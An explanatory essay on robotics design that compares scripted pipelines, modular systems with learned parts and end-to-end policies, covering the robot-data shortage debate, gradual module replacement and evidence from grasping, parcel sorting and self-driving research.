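# Scripted Primitives with Learned Parts versus End-to-End Learning from Raw Perception

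## What scripted, modular and end-to-end systems are

A machine such as a robot arm or a self-driving car has to turn sensor readings into motor commands. Its builders can write the rules for this by hand in code, or they can train a neural network on data to produce the commands. Many systems mix the two. Engineers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about the right mix and about whether to divide the job into separate parts at all.

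For example, a robot arm with a camera and a two-fingered gripper might have to pick up a mug from a table and place it upright on a shelf.

### Four ways to put a mug on a shelf

The oldest approach is to script every step, writing it as explicit code instead of learning it from data. The program segments the camera image, marking the pixels that belong to the mug. It estimates the mug's pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation) by fitting a stored 3D model to those pixels. It chooses a grasp from a list an engineer wrote for that model, then plans a collision-free path for the arm. The gripper closes, the arm carries the mug to a stored target pose on the shelf, and the gripper releases it.

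Each of these steps is a module, a part with a defined input and output that an engineer can test and replace alone. The interface is what one module passes to the next, and the most important interface in this arm is the pose. A primitive is a callable routine that does one job of seeing or acting, such as "find the mug" or "close the gripper". *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that program robots, separates high-level primitives from low-level ones. A high-level primitive may stack several objects in order with a single call, while a low-level one may only calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given point.

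The scripted arm works well with the mug it was programmed for but can fail with a different one, as Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019) explain in *kPAM*. If the new mug is larger than the stored model, moving it to the stored pose puts its bottom below the surface it should stand on. If the new mug is smaller and the arm has to hang it on a rack, the handle misses the peg. Both failures happen because the six numbers that define the stored pose were measured against one mug and don't describe another well enough, not because the code has a bug.

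So the team might keep the chain and learn one module. They label images of many mugs, train a network to locate the mug, and leave the path planner and gripper code unchanged. Manuelli and colleagues built a very similar system on a real arm, but they learned two modules, one for segmentation and one for finding keypoints. Their keypoint network returns the 3D positions of the centre of the mug's bottom, b, and the centre of its top, t. Let v be the unit vector from b to t. An ordinary optimiser then looks for the rigid motion T, with rotation part R, that minimises (1 − u·Rv)² subject to T(b) = g, where u points straight up and g is the chosen spot on the shelf. The penalty is zero exactly when the mug stands upright. The same optimisation problem works for every mug because it doesn't depend on the mug's size or the shape of its handle.

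Labelling 117 scenes took less than four hours. The team marked the points on 3D reconstructions and projected them back into every camera frame, which produced over 100,000 labelled images. The team trained the mug detector on 21 mugs and tested the arm on 40 others. The mug ended within 5 cm of its target in 116 of 118 trials. In one of the two failures, the arm placed a child's mug upside down because the detector had swapped top and bottom. The mug had been lying on its side with its handle out of the camera's view.

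A team can keep swapping scripted modules for learned ones, one at a time. This is called gradual replacement, or "ML-ification" in some engineers' slang. It works well with bootstrapping, in which the scripted or partly scripted arm does useful work from the start and so produces the data used to train its successors.

A third way to build the arm is to learn the hard part of the movement and call it from a script. The learned part is a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the robot currently observes. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, write it as π(u|o), the probability of each action u given the observation o. To grasp the mug, the policy might take over once the gripper is above the rim and adjust the wrist and fingers many times a second until the grip holds. This kind of fast, continuous control of movement and contact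 is a low-level skill. The script stays short and calls the policy like any other primitive: find the mug, move above it, call the grasping policy, check that the gripper is not empty, carry the mug and place it.

There are two main ways to train it. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through many grasps and the network learns to copy the recordings. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries different actions and receives a reward based on the result, such as one point whenever the mug leaves the table. A policy trained by imitation makes a small mistake, reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, and then makes a bigger mistake. Levine and colleagues call these compounding errors. In reinforcement learning, someone has to write the reward, and Manuelli and colleagues object that for a task like "upright on the shelf, whatever the mug", this only moves the problem of varying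 shapes into the reward.

How fast errors compound depends on the horizon, the number of decisions between the start of a task and its end. For the same mug task, a script that calls six primitives makes six decisions, while a network that commands the joints 15 times a second for 20 seconds makes 300.

A language model can also write the script. Fu and colleagues study models that write a Python program from primitives, run it on the robot, read the resulting messages and fix the code. Such a model is called a program-writing agent. Its harness is the software that supplies its inputs and tools and runs its output.

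Finally, a team can drop the script entirely and train an end-to-end policy, a single network that maps raw input, such as camera images, to actions. No one has to define intermediate quantities such as a mug's pose. Levine and colleagues trained a network with seven layers and 92,000 parameters to turn camera images and joint readings into motor torques on a two-armed PR2 robot. The tasks it learned included screwing a cap onto a bottle and placing a coat hanger on a rack. On these tasks, policies with jointly trained vision and control were more consistent and worked better in new positions than policies whose vision and control were trained separately. The method still relied on human structure. The team first trained the vision layers to predict object positions, and during training the system had access to the exact state of the robot and the objects.

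The current form of end-to-end learning is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts VLAs, which learn perception, planning and control jointly, with classical pipelines, in which engineers design and optimise each part independently. A VLA can also serve as the learned policy inside a larger program. *Embodied-Harness* (2026) mentions one such hybrid, Harness VLA, which combines hand-written primitives with a VLA whose weights stay frozen.

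In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare a VLA with a modular system and describe both with the formula a = π(o, q | L), which gives an action a from camera images o, joint positions q and an instruction L. The VLA, π0.5-DROID, was trained on 350 hours of demonstrations and runs at 15 Hz, using new images each time. The modular system, TiPToP, takes one stereo image, builds a 3D scene from it, plans the entire movement and carries it out without taking another picture. If a mug shifts as the fingers close, the VLA can react but TiPToP cannot. Modular systems need not have this limit, and Shen and colleagues say that TiPToP could be made to look again as it moves.

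Robot demonstrations take time to collect, so builders often turn to simulation, where an arm can grasp virtual mugs continuously. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a system built in simulation runs on a physical machine. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) traces the gap to visual and physical discrepancies. For example, light falls differently on real mugs, and real contact is messier. Another source of training signal is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce another system's behaviour. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Learning by Cheating, in which a teacher with access to the true positions of everything around the car trained a student that had only camera images. A scripted mug-grasping arm could act as a teacher in the same way.

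### A short history

The scripted approach descends from Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes five levels of software, including a library of "preprogrammed" actions such as PUSH and GO TO and, above it, a planner named STRIPS that arranged them into sequences. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, recall that the robot worked in half a dozen rooms with large blocks, which the team painted so that the camera could pick out their edges. This pattern became known as sense-plan-act, because information flows one way, from sensors to a model of the world, then to a plan, then to action. According to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, its shortcomings were clear by 1985, since the world could change while the robot was still planning, and a step that went wrong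 left the rest of the plan running in the wrong situation. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, instead trained a small network with 29 hidden units on 1,200 simulated road images, and it steered a van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. After half an hour of training, it drove about as well as a system that colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had tuned by hand for many months. Carefully designed policies then largely replaced small networks of this kind, according to Levine and colleagues, whose own robot was part of the return to end-to-end training with deep learning. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA, who acknowledged ALVINN as an inspiration in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network on about 72 hours of human driving to turn camera pixels into steering commands. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered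 about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads.

### How much a system learns, and how many modules it has

Scripted, modular and end-to-end systems differ in how much they learn from data and in how many modules they have. *A Case for Robot Learning*, an introductory essay by Reddy, places them on a single line, from robots that humans have hardwired for a task to robots that train themselves end to end. This picture is handy, but it doesn't separate the two differences.

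The mug arm can have more or fewer learned parts without changing how modular it is, and the reverse is also true. Suppose the team uses learning for the segmenter, then the keypoint detector, then the choice of grasp, then the movement, training each on its own data and keeping the same interfaces between them. No scripted step remains, but the arm has as many modules as before, and an engineer can still look at the two keypoints and notice that they are the wrong way round. Old code can show the opposite combination, with one long hand-written program in which no part runs without the rest. That program learns nothing and has, in effect, a single module.

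Real systems vary in the same way. TiPToP gets depth estimates, candidate grasps and object labels from large pretrained networks, then passes them to a planner and a conventional motion controller. Most of its perception is learned, but it is still thoroughly modular. Reddy gives the example of Dex-Net, a project whose network predicts how likely a grasp is to succeed. The network learns from data, but its output does not drive the motors, so Reddy does not count it as end-to-end.

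The terminology is most confused in driving research, where Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded". In the narrow sense, it covers a network like NVIDIA's, which goes from pixels to steering. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that they could not clearly separate the part of that network that extracts features from the part that steers. But many researchers also apply the term to UniAD, which has distinct learned parts for detecting and tracking other road users, mapping the road, predicting what will happen and planning the car's path. Guan and colleagues count UniAD as end-to-end because its parts are organised around the final plan and optimised to support it. Their definition depends on the training objective, so a system can qualify even if it has a lot of internal structure.

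So when someone describes a system as end-to-end, it helps to know what each part was trained to get right. In the mug arm with separately learned modules, the keypoint detector learns to match human labels, and a better detector can replace it without changes to the rest. When parts are trained together, engineers may still be able to read what passes between them, but replacing one part alone is probably harder because the others have adapted to its particular outputs. UniAD is therefore a borderline case. It is fully learned and has named parts with readable outputs, but those parts are less independent than the modules of a classical pipeline.

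People who build such agents tend towards one of four positions. Some would script the whole system, deploy it, and replace scripted parts with learned modules one by one as data accumulates. Some would train a single network to map raw input to actions and let it learn its own intermediate steps. Others would train every part but keep fixed interfaces between the parts, so that engineers can read and test what passes through them. A newer group would keep the scripts but have a language model write, run and repair them.

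## The case for starting with scripts and replacing them step by step

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, argues for gradual replacement because robots lack training data. Language models learned from a large part of the internet. Robots need recordings that pair what their cameras saw with what their motors did, and nobody has a comparable stock of those. Goldberg's *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), puts the gap at 100,000 years.

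Goldberg got the 100,000-year figure by converting a large vision-language model's training tokens, the word fragments and image patches it processes, into the time a person would need to read or look at them. In an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he described the same calculation with text alone. A rough check gives a similar figure. Someone who reads five tokens a second, about 225 words a minute, without sleeping would need about 95,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, and Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training sets of the biggest current models at tens of trillions. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and machines had taken a little under a year to make it. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

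Goldberg doubts that the usual data sources will speed this up soon. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records every joint, so eight hours of tedious work yield eight hours of data. Simulation is much faster, and he agrees that it works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. The company Skild AI has since extended this to football, training a model through more than 140 years of simulated play that carried over to real robots, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Gripping is harder to simulate because it depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with the microscopic texture of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing hands at work, but nobody can yet reliably recover exact finger movements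 from two-dimensional footage.

The remaining source of data is robots already in use. Most of them repeat one weld or one spray pattern all day, and their owners save little of the data. A general-purpose robot would produce far more varied recordings, but it doesn't exist yet. In the talk abstract *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) proposes bootstrapping. A company picks a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly do, gets a robot to do it well enough that customers pay, and records everything. The data improve the robot and help it learn related skills, which bring in more data. He calls this a "data flywheel" and points out that it works only if the robot earns its buyers a real return.

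To get a robot to that level, Goldberg would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering: geometry, physics and standard control methods, all in separate modules. His main evidence is Ambi, whose machines sorted more than 100 million parcels over four years and collected 22 years of robot data, counted by adding up the hours of the whole fleet. Ambi Robotics (2025) counted the same way when it equated 150,000 hours with one robot working around the clock for 17 years. The parcel and data figures imply about one parcel every seven seconds. A machine drops a parcel a few times an hour and a person helps out, which suggests that well under 1% of parcels cause trouble. Goldberg also cites the robotaxi company Waymo, but says only that he has been told it uses a similar mix.

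In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg tested how useful Ambi's recordings were. They pre-trained a model on 20 million images from the working robots, then fine-tuned it to judge depth and to predict which grasps would succeed. Its errors were 19% lower on depth and 16% lower on grasps than those of the models Ambi already had in service. Pre-training on public image datasets instead made the depth error 23% higher, so recordings from the job itself do seem to be more useful. Their account also weakens one of Goldberg's doubts, because simulation was good enough for picking up parcels, at least to start with. Ambi initially trained its robots to grasp in simulation, which let it get machines to customers without collecting real data first.

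Goldberg accepts the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that methods relying on data eventually overtake hand-built ones, and he expects those methods to produce general-purpose robots. He disagrees about when this will happen. In the interview he ruled out humanoid robots that work as surgeons or butlers within two years, five years or "even 10 years".

### How to replace one module at a time

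For the mug arm, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Script the arm until it does something useful, with learned parts wherever they already work.
2. Deploy it with a person on call who takes over when it gets stuck.
3. Log every image, every value that one module passes to the next, every motor command and every takeover.
4. Count the failures that each module causes.
5. Train a replacement for the worst module on the logs.
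6. Run the replacement alongside the old module on live input, and record its output without letting it act.
7. Swap it in if it does better, then go back to step 4.

Software teams have followed much the same advice for years. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Martin Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice for engineers, begins with the rule "Don't be afraid to launch a product without machine learning." Zinkevich estimates that where learning would improve a product by 100%, a simple rule of thumb gets halfway there. An app store can rank apps by number of installs, for example. The second rule is to measure as much as possible before building any model. The third limits scripting to simple heuristics. These are enough to launch a product, but a complex heuristic becomes impossible to maintain, so the team should switch to learning once it has data. Zinkevich would also feed the old heuristics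 into the new model. On the mug arm, that could mean giving the learned grasping module the scripted module's choice as an extra input.

Zinkevich warns that if a website records only the posts that users saw, nobody can use the records to work out why other posts went unseen. Similarly, an arm whose script never lifts mugs by the handle leaves no record of handle grasps. The team can collect the missing data by having the arm occasionally try a different grasp while a person watches.

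Step 6 has a similar weakness. It works well for perception modules, because the team can compare the new pose estimate with where the mug turned out to be, but less well for modules that choose actions. If the new module would have gripped the handle and the old one gripped the rim, the logs don't show whether the handle grip would have held. At some point the new module has to control the arm, first on a small share of the mugs.

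Engineers can choose which module to replace by multiplying the modules' success rates. Suppose the logs show that the arm finds the mug 99% of the time, estimates its pose correctly 97% of the time, grasps it 90% of the time and places it 98% of the time. If all four steps have to work, the arm succeeds on 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 84.7% of attempts. A learned grasping module that succeeds 96% of the time raises the total to 90.3%, which cuts failures from about 153 to about 97 per 1,000 attempts. Making the mug finder perfect would raise the total only to 85.6%.

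Before training anything, though, the team should probably script a check for an empty gripper and a second attempt. If second attempts also worked 90% of the time, grasping would succeed 99% of the time and the whole arm 93.2%, which is better than the result with the learned module. Second attempts usually succeed less often than that, because whatever made the first grasp fail is often still there.

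Multiplying the rates is valid only if failures are independent, meaning that a mug is no more likely to slip out of the gripper when the arm has misjudged its pose. A shiny mug could easily cause both problems. With the same four rates, the true total could be as low as 84%, if no attempt has two failures, or as high as 90%, if every other failure happens on an attempt where the grasp also fails. If engineers measure each module only on attempts where the earlier ones worked, the product is exact without assuming independence. But those rates hold only for that set of modules. For example, a new grasping network that tends to pick mugs up by the handle may leave them at an angle where the placing code fails.

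The gains also shrink as the system improves. For a system of four modules to succeed 99% of the time, each module must succeed about 99.75% of the time, and at that rate the logs contain few failures to learn from.

### Do robots need 100,000 years of data?

Goldberg's estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that people will keep collecting robot data at about the 2024 rate, which has already proved wrong. His one-year dataset matches the 10,000 hours that Satish and colleagues list for π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and the largest collections have since grown about a hundredfold. Two of the newer ones belong to the start-up Generalist. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes the first of these. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that another belongs to NVIDIA.

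| Collection | Date | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | Who did the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 training data | by January 2025 | 10,000 | 1.1 | robots | Satish and colleagues |
| Ambi, all sorting data | January 2025 | 200,000 | 23 | robots in service | Satish and colleagues |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | people with recording devices | Generalist |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | people with wearable devices | Generalist |
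| Human-1M | November 2026 | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 public | 114 | people filmed from their own viewpoint | O'Shei |

Most of this growth came from people who wear cameras and sensors while they do ordinary manual work, a source that was not on Goldberg's list. Robots still collect data slowly. A Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots has delivered nearly 30,000 hours, according to Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. By November 2025 Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, as much as Physical Intelligence had gathered in a year. The public dataset *Egocentric-100K* holds 100,405 hours at an average of about seven hours per worker, so roughly 14,000 people contributed.

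Even at 10,000 hours a week, collecting Goldberg's total of 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. A person wearing the devices still records only one hour of data per hour of work, but far more people than robots are working. About 440,000 people wearing them for one full-time working year would together record that much data, though this would be very expensive.

As O'Shei notes, human recordings show where the hands went but not the forces at the joints, the sense of touch or the limits of a particular gripper. Tracking the head and hands along with the video makes it easier to map the movements onto a robot. *EgoScale* (2026) provides some evidence that training on human video works. It trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of human video labelled with actions and found that the model's prediction error on held-out data fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours. This error strongly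 correlated with how well real robots then performed.

The roboticist Chris Paxton redid Goldberg's calculation in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* and got a much smaller gap. He set the target at the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2 and assumed that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot running nonstop would need about 6,300 years, which he raised to 70,000 to allow for downtime and useless recordings. He then divided by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gave 0.7 years and a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. The last two divisions are too generous, because ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for each robot year make 21 years of data, not 100. Dividing by 21 instead gives a little over three years. Paxton warns that the different kinds of data may not combine this simply,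 especially if contact between gripper and object turns out to be the hard part.

There is little evidence for the other assumption, that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text. Generalist trained GEN-1 on 57 years of human activity and then gave it about an hour of robot data for each new task. It reached 99% success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Across these tasks, the earlier GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a network without the pre-training averaged 19%. Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a successor that can copy a task from one demonstration of a few seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, and 83% of the time after training on five minutes of data for each. So less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years was enough for simple jobs, though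 Generalist says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% success on some of the tasks it tried.

The scaling law for Generalist's robot model GEN-0 gives no reason to think that robots will have enough training data once they have as much as a language model. The law is L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the error in predicting the next action on a given task, D is the amount of pre-training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to that task. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−α) whatever the starting point, so the curve has no threshold at which a robot suddenly becomes capable. How much data is enough depends on how small the error must be, which differs between tasks such as folding a T-shirt and wiring a plug.

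Generalist also found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume, which is a problem for the flywheel. Twenty-two years of data from handling parcels would probably do little to help a robot with laundry. Paxton similarly points out that most working robots repeat the same task in similar buildings. Goldberg proposes expanding into neighbouring skills, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Ambi has since begun to license its software for other companies' warehouse robots, which should bring in more data. So far, Ambi has expanded only within warehouses.

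Still, bootstrapping can work even if the 100,000-year figure is wrong, as long as a partly scripted robot can do a paying job before an end-to-end policy can. That happened in parcel sorting. But if GEN-1 or its successors can earn money folding boxes, they can start a flywheel with no scripts to replace. Sergey Levine, first author of the 2015 work on the PR2 robot and now a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects something like this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he described a "self-improvement flywheel" that was about to start, and his median date for robots that run a household unaided was 2030. In a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, Goldberg still called the shortage of data the central problem.

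### The debate over whether data will solve robotics

In May 2025 in Atlanta, Goldberg moderated a debate at ICRA, a large robotics conference, on the motion "Data will solve robotics and automation". Three roboticists argued each side. *Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the debate and was published alongside Goldberg's editorial.

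Daniela Rus of MIT, speaking for the motion, said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. She argued that nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles, so robots have to learn it from data. Her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As its team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued that data give a fragmented field a common foundation, and that for complex tasks experiments have to come before models.

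Against the motion, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland said that real-world data are scarce, and that a new recording helps only if it contains something new. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the energy use and to the risk from rare cases, since a robot that handles more than 99 per cent of situations can still do serious harm in the rest.

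Park's point matters a lot for step 2 of the replacement procedure, which keeps a person on call. Someone can easily pick up a parcel that Ambi's machine has dropped, but a person watching a car at speed may have no time to step in. Bootstrapping is therefore easiest where mistakes do little harm, and the logs also collect useful failures fastest there. Tedrake's apple example raises a different problem for gradual replacement. If recovery behaviour appears once there are enough demonstrations, the hours engineers spend scripting it will look largely wasted a few years later.

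According to the blog post *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), the organisers assigned the sides, and the speakers moved towards their own opinions as the session went on. The three-against-three split is therefore not a poll, and all six speakers favoured some mixture. A question from the audience showed how blurred the line is, since synthetic data come from a simulator, which is a model that engineers wrote.

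Paxton used to favour planning and modular methods, and in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, written after the debate, he explained why he had changed his mind. He credits ALOHA, which provided a cheap set of robot arms for teleoperation, and UMI, which let people record demonstrations with a handheld gripper and no robot. He thought that easy data collection removed the main reason for relying on hand-built structure. He still expects robots to have modules, but he expects engineers to train them together, end to end, and to divide them according to the available data.

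## The case for training one network from raw input to action

Goldberg uses hand-written structure to get a robot working while data accumulate. Advocates of end-to-end learning would rather put that effort into data and training from the start. Their main text is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Goldberg accepts that conclusion for the long run.

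In 1997, a chess program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that relied on built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes from such cases that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ...". He argues that building in researchers' knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning.

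Eric Jang, then a research scientist in Google's robotics group, applied this kind of reasoning to robots. Jang (2021), in *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots*, gave three reasons for end-to-end learning:

1. It worked elsewhere. Speech software used to cut audio into segments, detect phonemes and assemble them into words, and a single network trained on raw audio now does far better. Jang's lab already had a network that could grasp unfamiliar objects using one colour camera and the arm's position.
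2. Many tasks have shortcuts. A honeybee slows down for a landing by keeping the image of its target expanding at a constant rate, so it never has to work out where the target is. People catch a ball by moving so that it stays at the same point in their field of view. A pipeline that first estimates positions and then plans a path does more work and has more chances to go wrong.
3. People can't put most of their skill into words. Anyone can recognise a cow, but a list of its features written afterwards doesn't describe how they did it, so code based on the list will fall short.

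Alex Kendall makes a more commercial argument. He founded the self-driving company Wayve in 2017 to replace separate modules for perception, mapping, planning and control with one network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he explained that Wayve supplies many carmakers and can't afford to build a separate system for each. More than 99% of the cost goes into a base model that they all share. Wayve gave journalists rides in Tokyo four months after it first drove there, in a Nissan that was also new to it. When it expanded from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance. Germany took much less, because the model had already learned to drive on the right.

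Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, used to work on a modular system, which he found easier to debug. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he gave three reasons for Tesla's switch to one network. He said that interfaces between modules lose information and that nobody can write down what people want from a driver. His third reason is that the computing time of hand-written code varies by situation because the code branches, while a single network takes the same time on every pass.

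### What a hand-chosen interface throws away

Let X be everything the sensors record, Z the summary that a perception module computes from X, and Y the best action. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No planner that receives only Z can therefore recover what the perception module left out.

Elluswamy describes a car on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. The oncoming lane is visibly empty for a long way, so the car should go around. He uses the example mainly to show how hard it is to code values, but it also illustrates the problem with interfaces. If the perception module passes on only vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, the planner gets no information about the puddle. Engineers can add puddles to the list, but the planner also needs the puddle's size, how far the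 car can see and how certain the perception module is that nobody is coming.

The perception module's uncertainty is easily lost before it reaches the planner. Suppose engineers assign a penalty of 5 to driving through the puddle and 10,000 to a head-on collision, and the perception module labels the other lane "clear" whenever it puts the chance of an oncoming car below 1%. If the chance is 0.01%, going around the puddle has an expected penalty of 1, so the car should go around. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected penalty is 50, so the car should drive through. The planner receives the same label both times, so it must get one of the cases wrong. Passing on the probability would fix this example, but Elluswamy says that carrying such uncertainties through an entire driving system is very hard.

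Even Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo and a leading defender of modules, accepts part of this argument. He said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can simply "enumerate a set of variables" that would make a good driver. Waymo lets training decide much of what passes between its modules, but keeps them separate so that it can test each one.

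The inequality alone doesn't settle the argument, because it also applies to every layer of a neural network. Tesla's network reduces roughly two billion tokens of input, covering about 30 seconds of driving, to two outputs: steering and acceleration. Both designs discard almost all of their input, but engineers decide what a modular system keeps, while an end-to-end system learns to keep whatever helps it predict good actions. It can also learn to keep the wrong information. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to brake because tree branches are shaking. A planner that never receives information about branches can't make that mistake, which is an advantage when there are few recordings to correct the mistake.

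### Training every part for the final task

Separately trained modules can also do well on their own tests without helping the whole system much. For example, an arm might rely on a vision network to push a block into a hole with 2 mm to spare. One network misjudges the hole's position by 5 mm sideways and 5 mm in depth, and another by 1 mm sideways and 10 mm in depth. The first has the lower squared error, the usual training target (50 against 101). But the arm can push until it meets resistance, so depth hardly matters, and only the second network gets the block into the hole.

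End-to-end training corrects this because the error signal starts from the action. If the vision network has weights θ and output z, the control network turns z into an action a, and the loss ℓ measures how bad that action is, then the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂a) · (∂a/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ).

The middle term measures how much the action changes when the vision output changes, so depth errors that don't affect the action produce almost no correction, while sideways errors produce a large one.

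Levine and colleagues tested this idea on their PR2 robot by comparing three versions of the same system. In the position version, a vision network predicted the target's position as three points in space (nine numbers), which a control network took as input. In the feature version, the control network instead received the 32 image points (64 numbers) that the vision network had learned to track while training to predict positions, and the vision layers stayed fixed. The joint version had the same architecture as the feature version, but the team trained vision and control together. The table gives success rates with targets in new places and, for the hammer, new grips.

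| Task | Trials | Position version | Feature version | Joint version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 24 | 58.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Put a block into a shape-sorting cube | 36 | 0% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 60 | 18.3% | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 12 | – | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Across the first three tasks, the position version succeeded 21% of the time, the feature version 80% and the joint version 91%. So most of the gain came from passing on more information, and training the parts together added about 11 percentage points. Joint training mattered more when clutter or other distractors were in view. Under those conditions, the joint version succeeded in 79% of trials across all four tasks and the feature version in 47%. Joint training also changed what the vision layers tracked. For the bottle, they followed points on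 both sides, including one on the cap, while the network trained only to predict positions followed points on the right edge.

The position version had some handicaps that a better module might not have. Its estimates were off by a little over a centimetre, and many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. The robot also held the hanger and the hammer at varying angles, which it could judge only from the camera, but the predicted position described only the target. A modular team could add the angle to the interface, but would first have to notice that it was missing. The joint version did poorly when the background changed drastically or when other objects touched or covered the target. But it learned each task in three to four hours, with only about 15 minutes of robot trials.

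### Easier to show than to code

Even if a module passes on everything relevant, someone still has to write rules for what the robot should do with it. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and Elluswamy says the right choice varies with speed and situation. He also showed a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and another backing up and driving around geese that were standing still. A programmer would need rules for judging what each bird intended. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. Tesla trains its network on human driving so that it learns the trade-offs people make.

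Jang makes the same argument about spreading jam on toast. A programmer might write routines to hold the toast, scoop the jam, drop it and spread it. But the toaster may be unplugged, the jar may be almost empty, or the last slice may be lying crust side up. He calls it "utterly hopeless" to capture all of this in a giant hand-coded program. With a learned policy, engineers can add a recording of each surprise to the training data, without deciding in advance which routine should handle it.

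Learning from people also means learning from bad drivers, whom Elluswamy describes as doing "horrible things for no good reason", so someone has to choose the recordings. Tesla's cars produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and its engineers set up triggers that pick out rare events worth training on. Choosing recordings moves some value judgements from the code into the data. Choosing good examples is probably easier than writing a formula for good driving, but a bad choice is harder to find later than a wrong number in a program.

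Training data can also depend on the code used to record it. Jang describes policies that got worse after a colleague changed the code that converts gripper positions into joint angles, because the demonstrations had been recorded with the old code. He also found a demonstration in which the robot did nothing for five minutes, probably because the operator had left the recording running. Data problems like these can ruin a policy even when the learning code is correct.

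### What end-to-end policies can do by late 2026

Today's vision-language-action models (VLAs) descend from RT-2, which Google made in 2023 by training a vision-language model to output robot actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed what was possible years before chatbots became capable agents.

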